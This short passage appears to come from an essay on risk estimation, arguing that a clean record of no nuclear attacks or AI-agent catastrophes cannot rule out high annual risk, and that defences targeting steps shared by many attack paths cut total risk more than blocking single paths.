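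The absence of past catastrophes doesn't show that the risk is low. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear attack since 1945, but there would be a 5% chance of that even if the annual risk were 3.7%. Capable AI agents have existed for perhaps three years, so even an annual risk of 63% would leave a 5% chance of no catastrophe so far. The risk is almost certainly lower than that, but the record alone can't rule it out. The record is even less helpful for human extinction, because people can only observe a history in which it hasn't happened.

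With so little evidence, a long scenario is a poor way to estimate a probability, but it can still help in choosing defences. In the example of 50 paths, blocking one path barely changes the total probability. Halving the chance of a shared step cuts the total probability from 20% to 10%, and a government can work this out without knowing which path an attacker would take.
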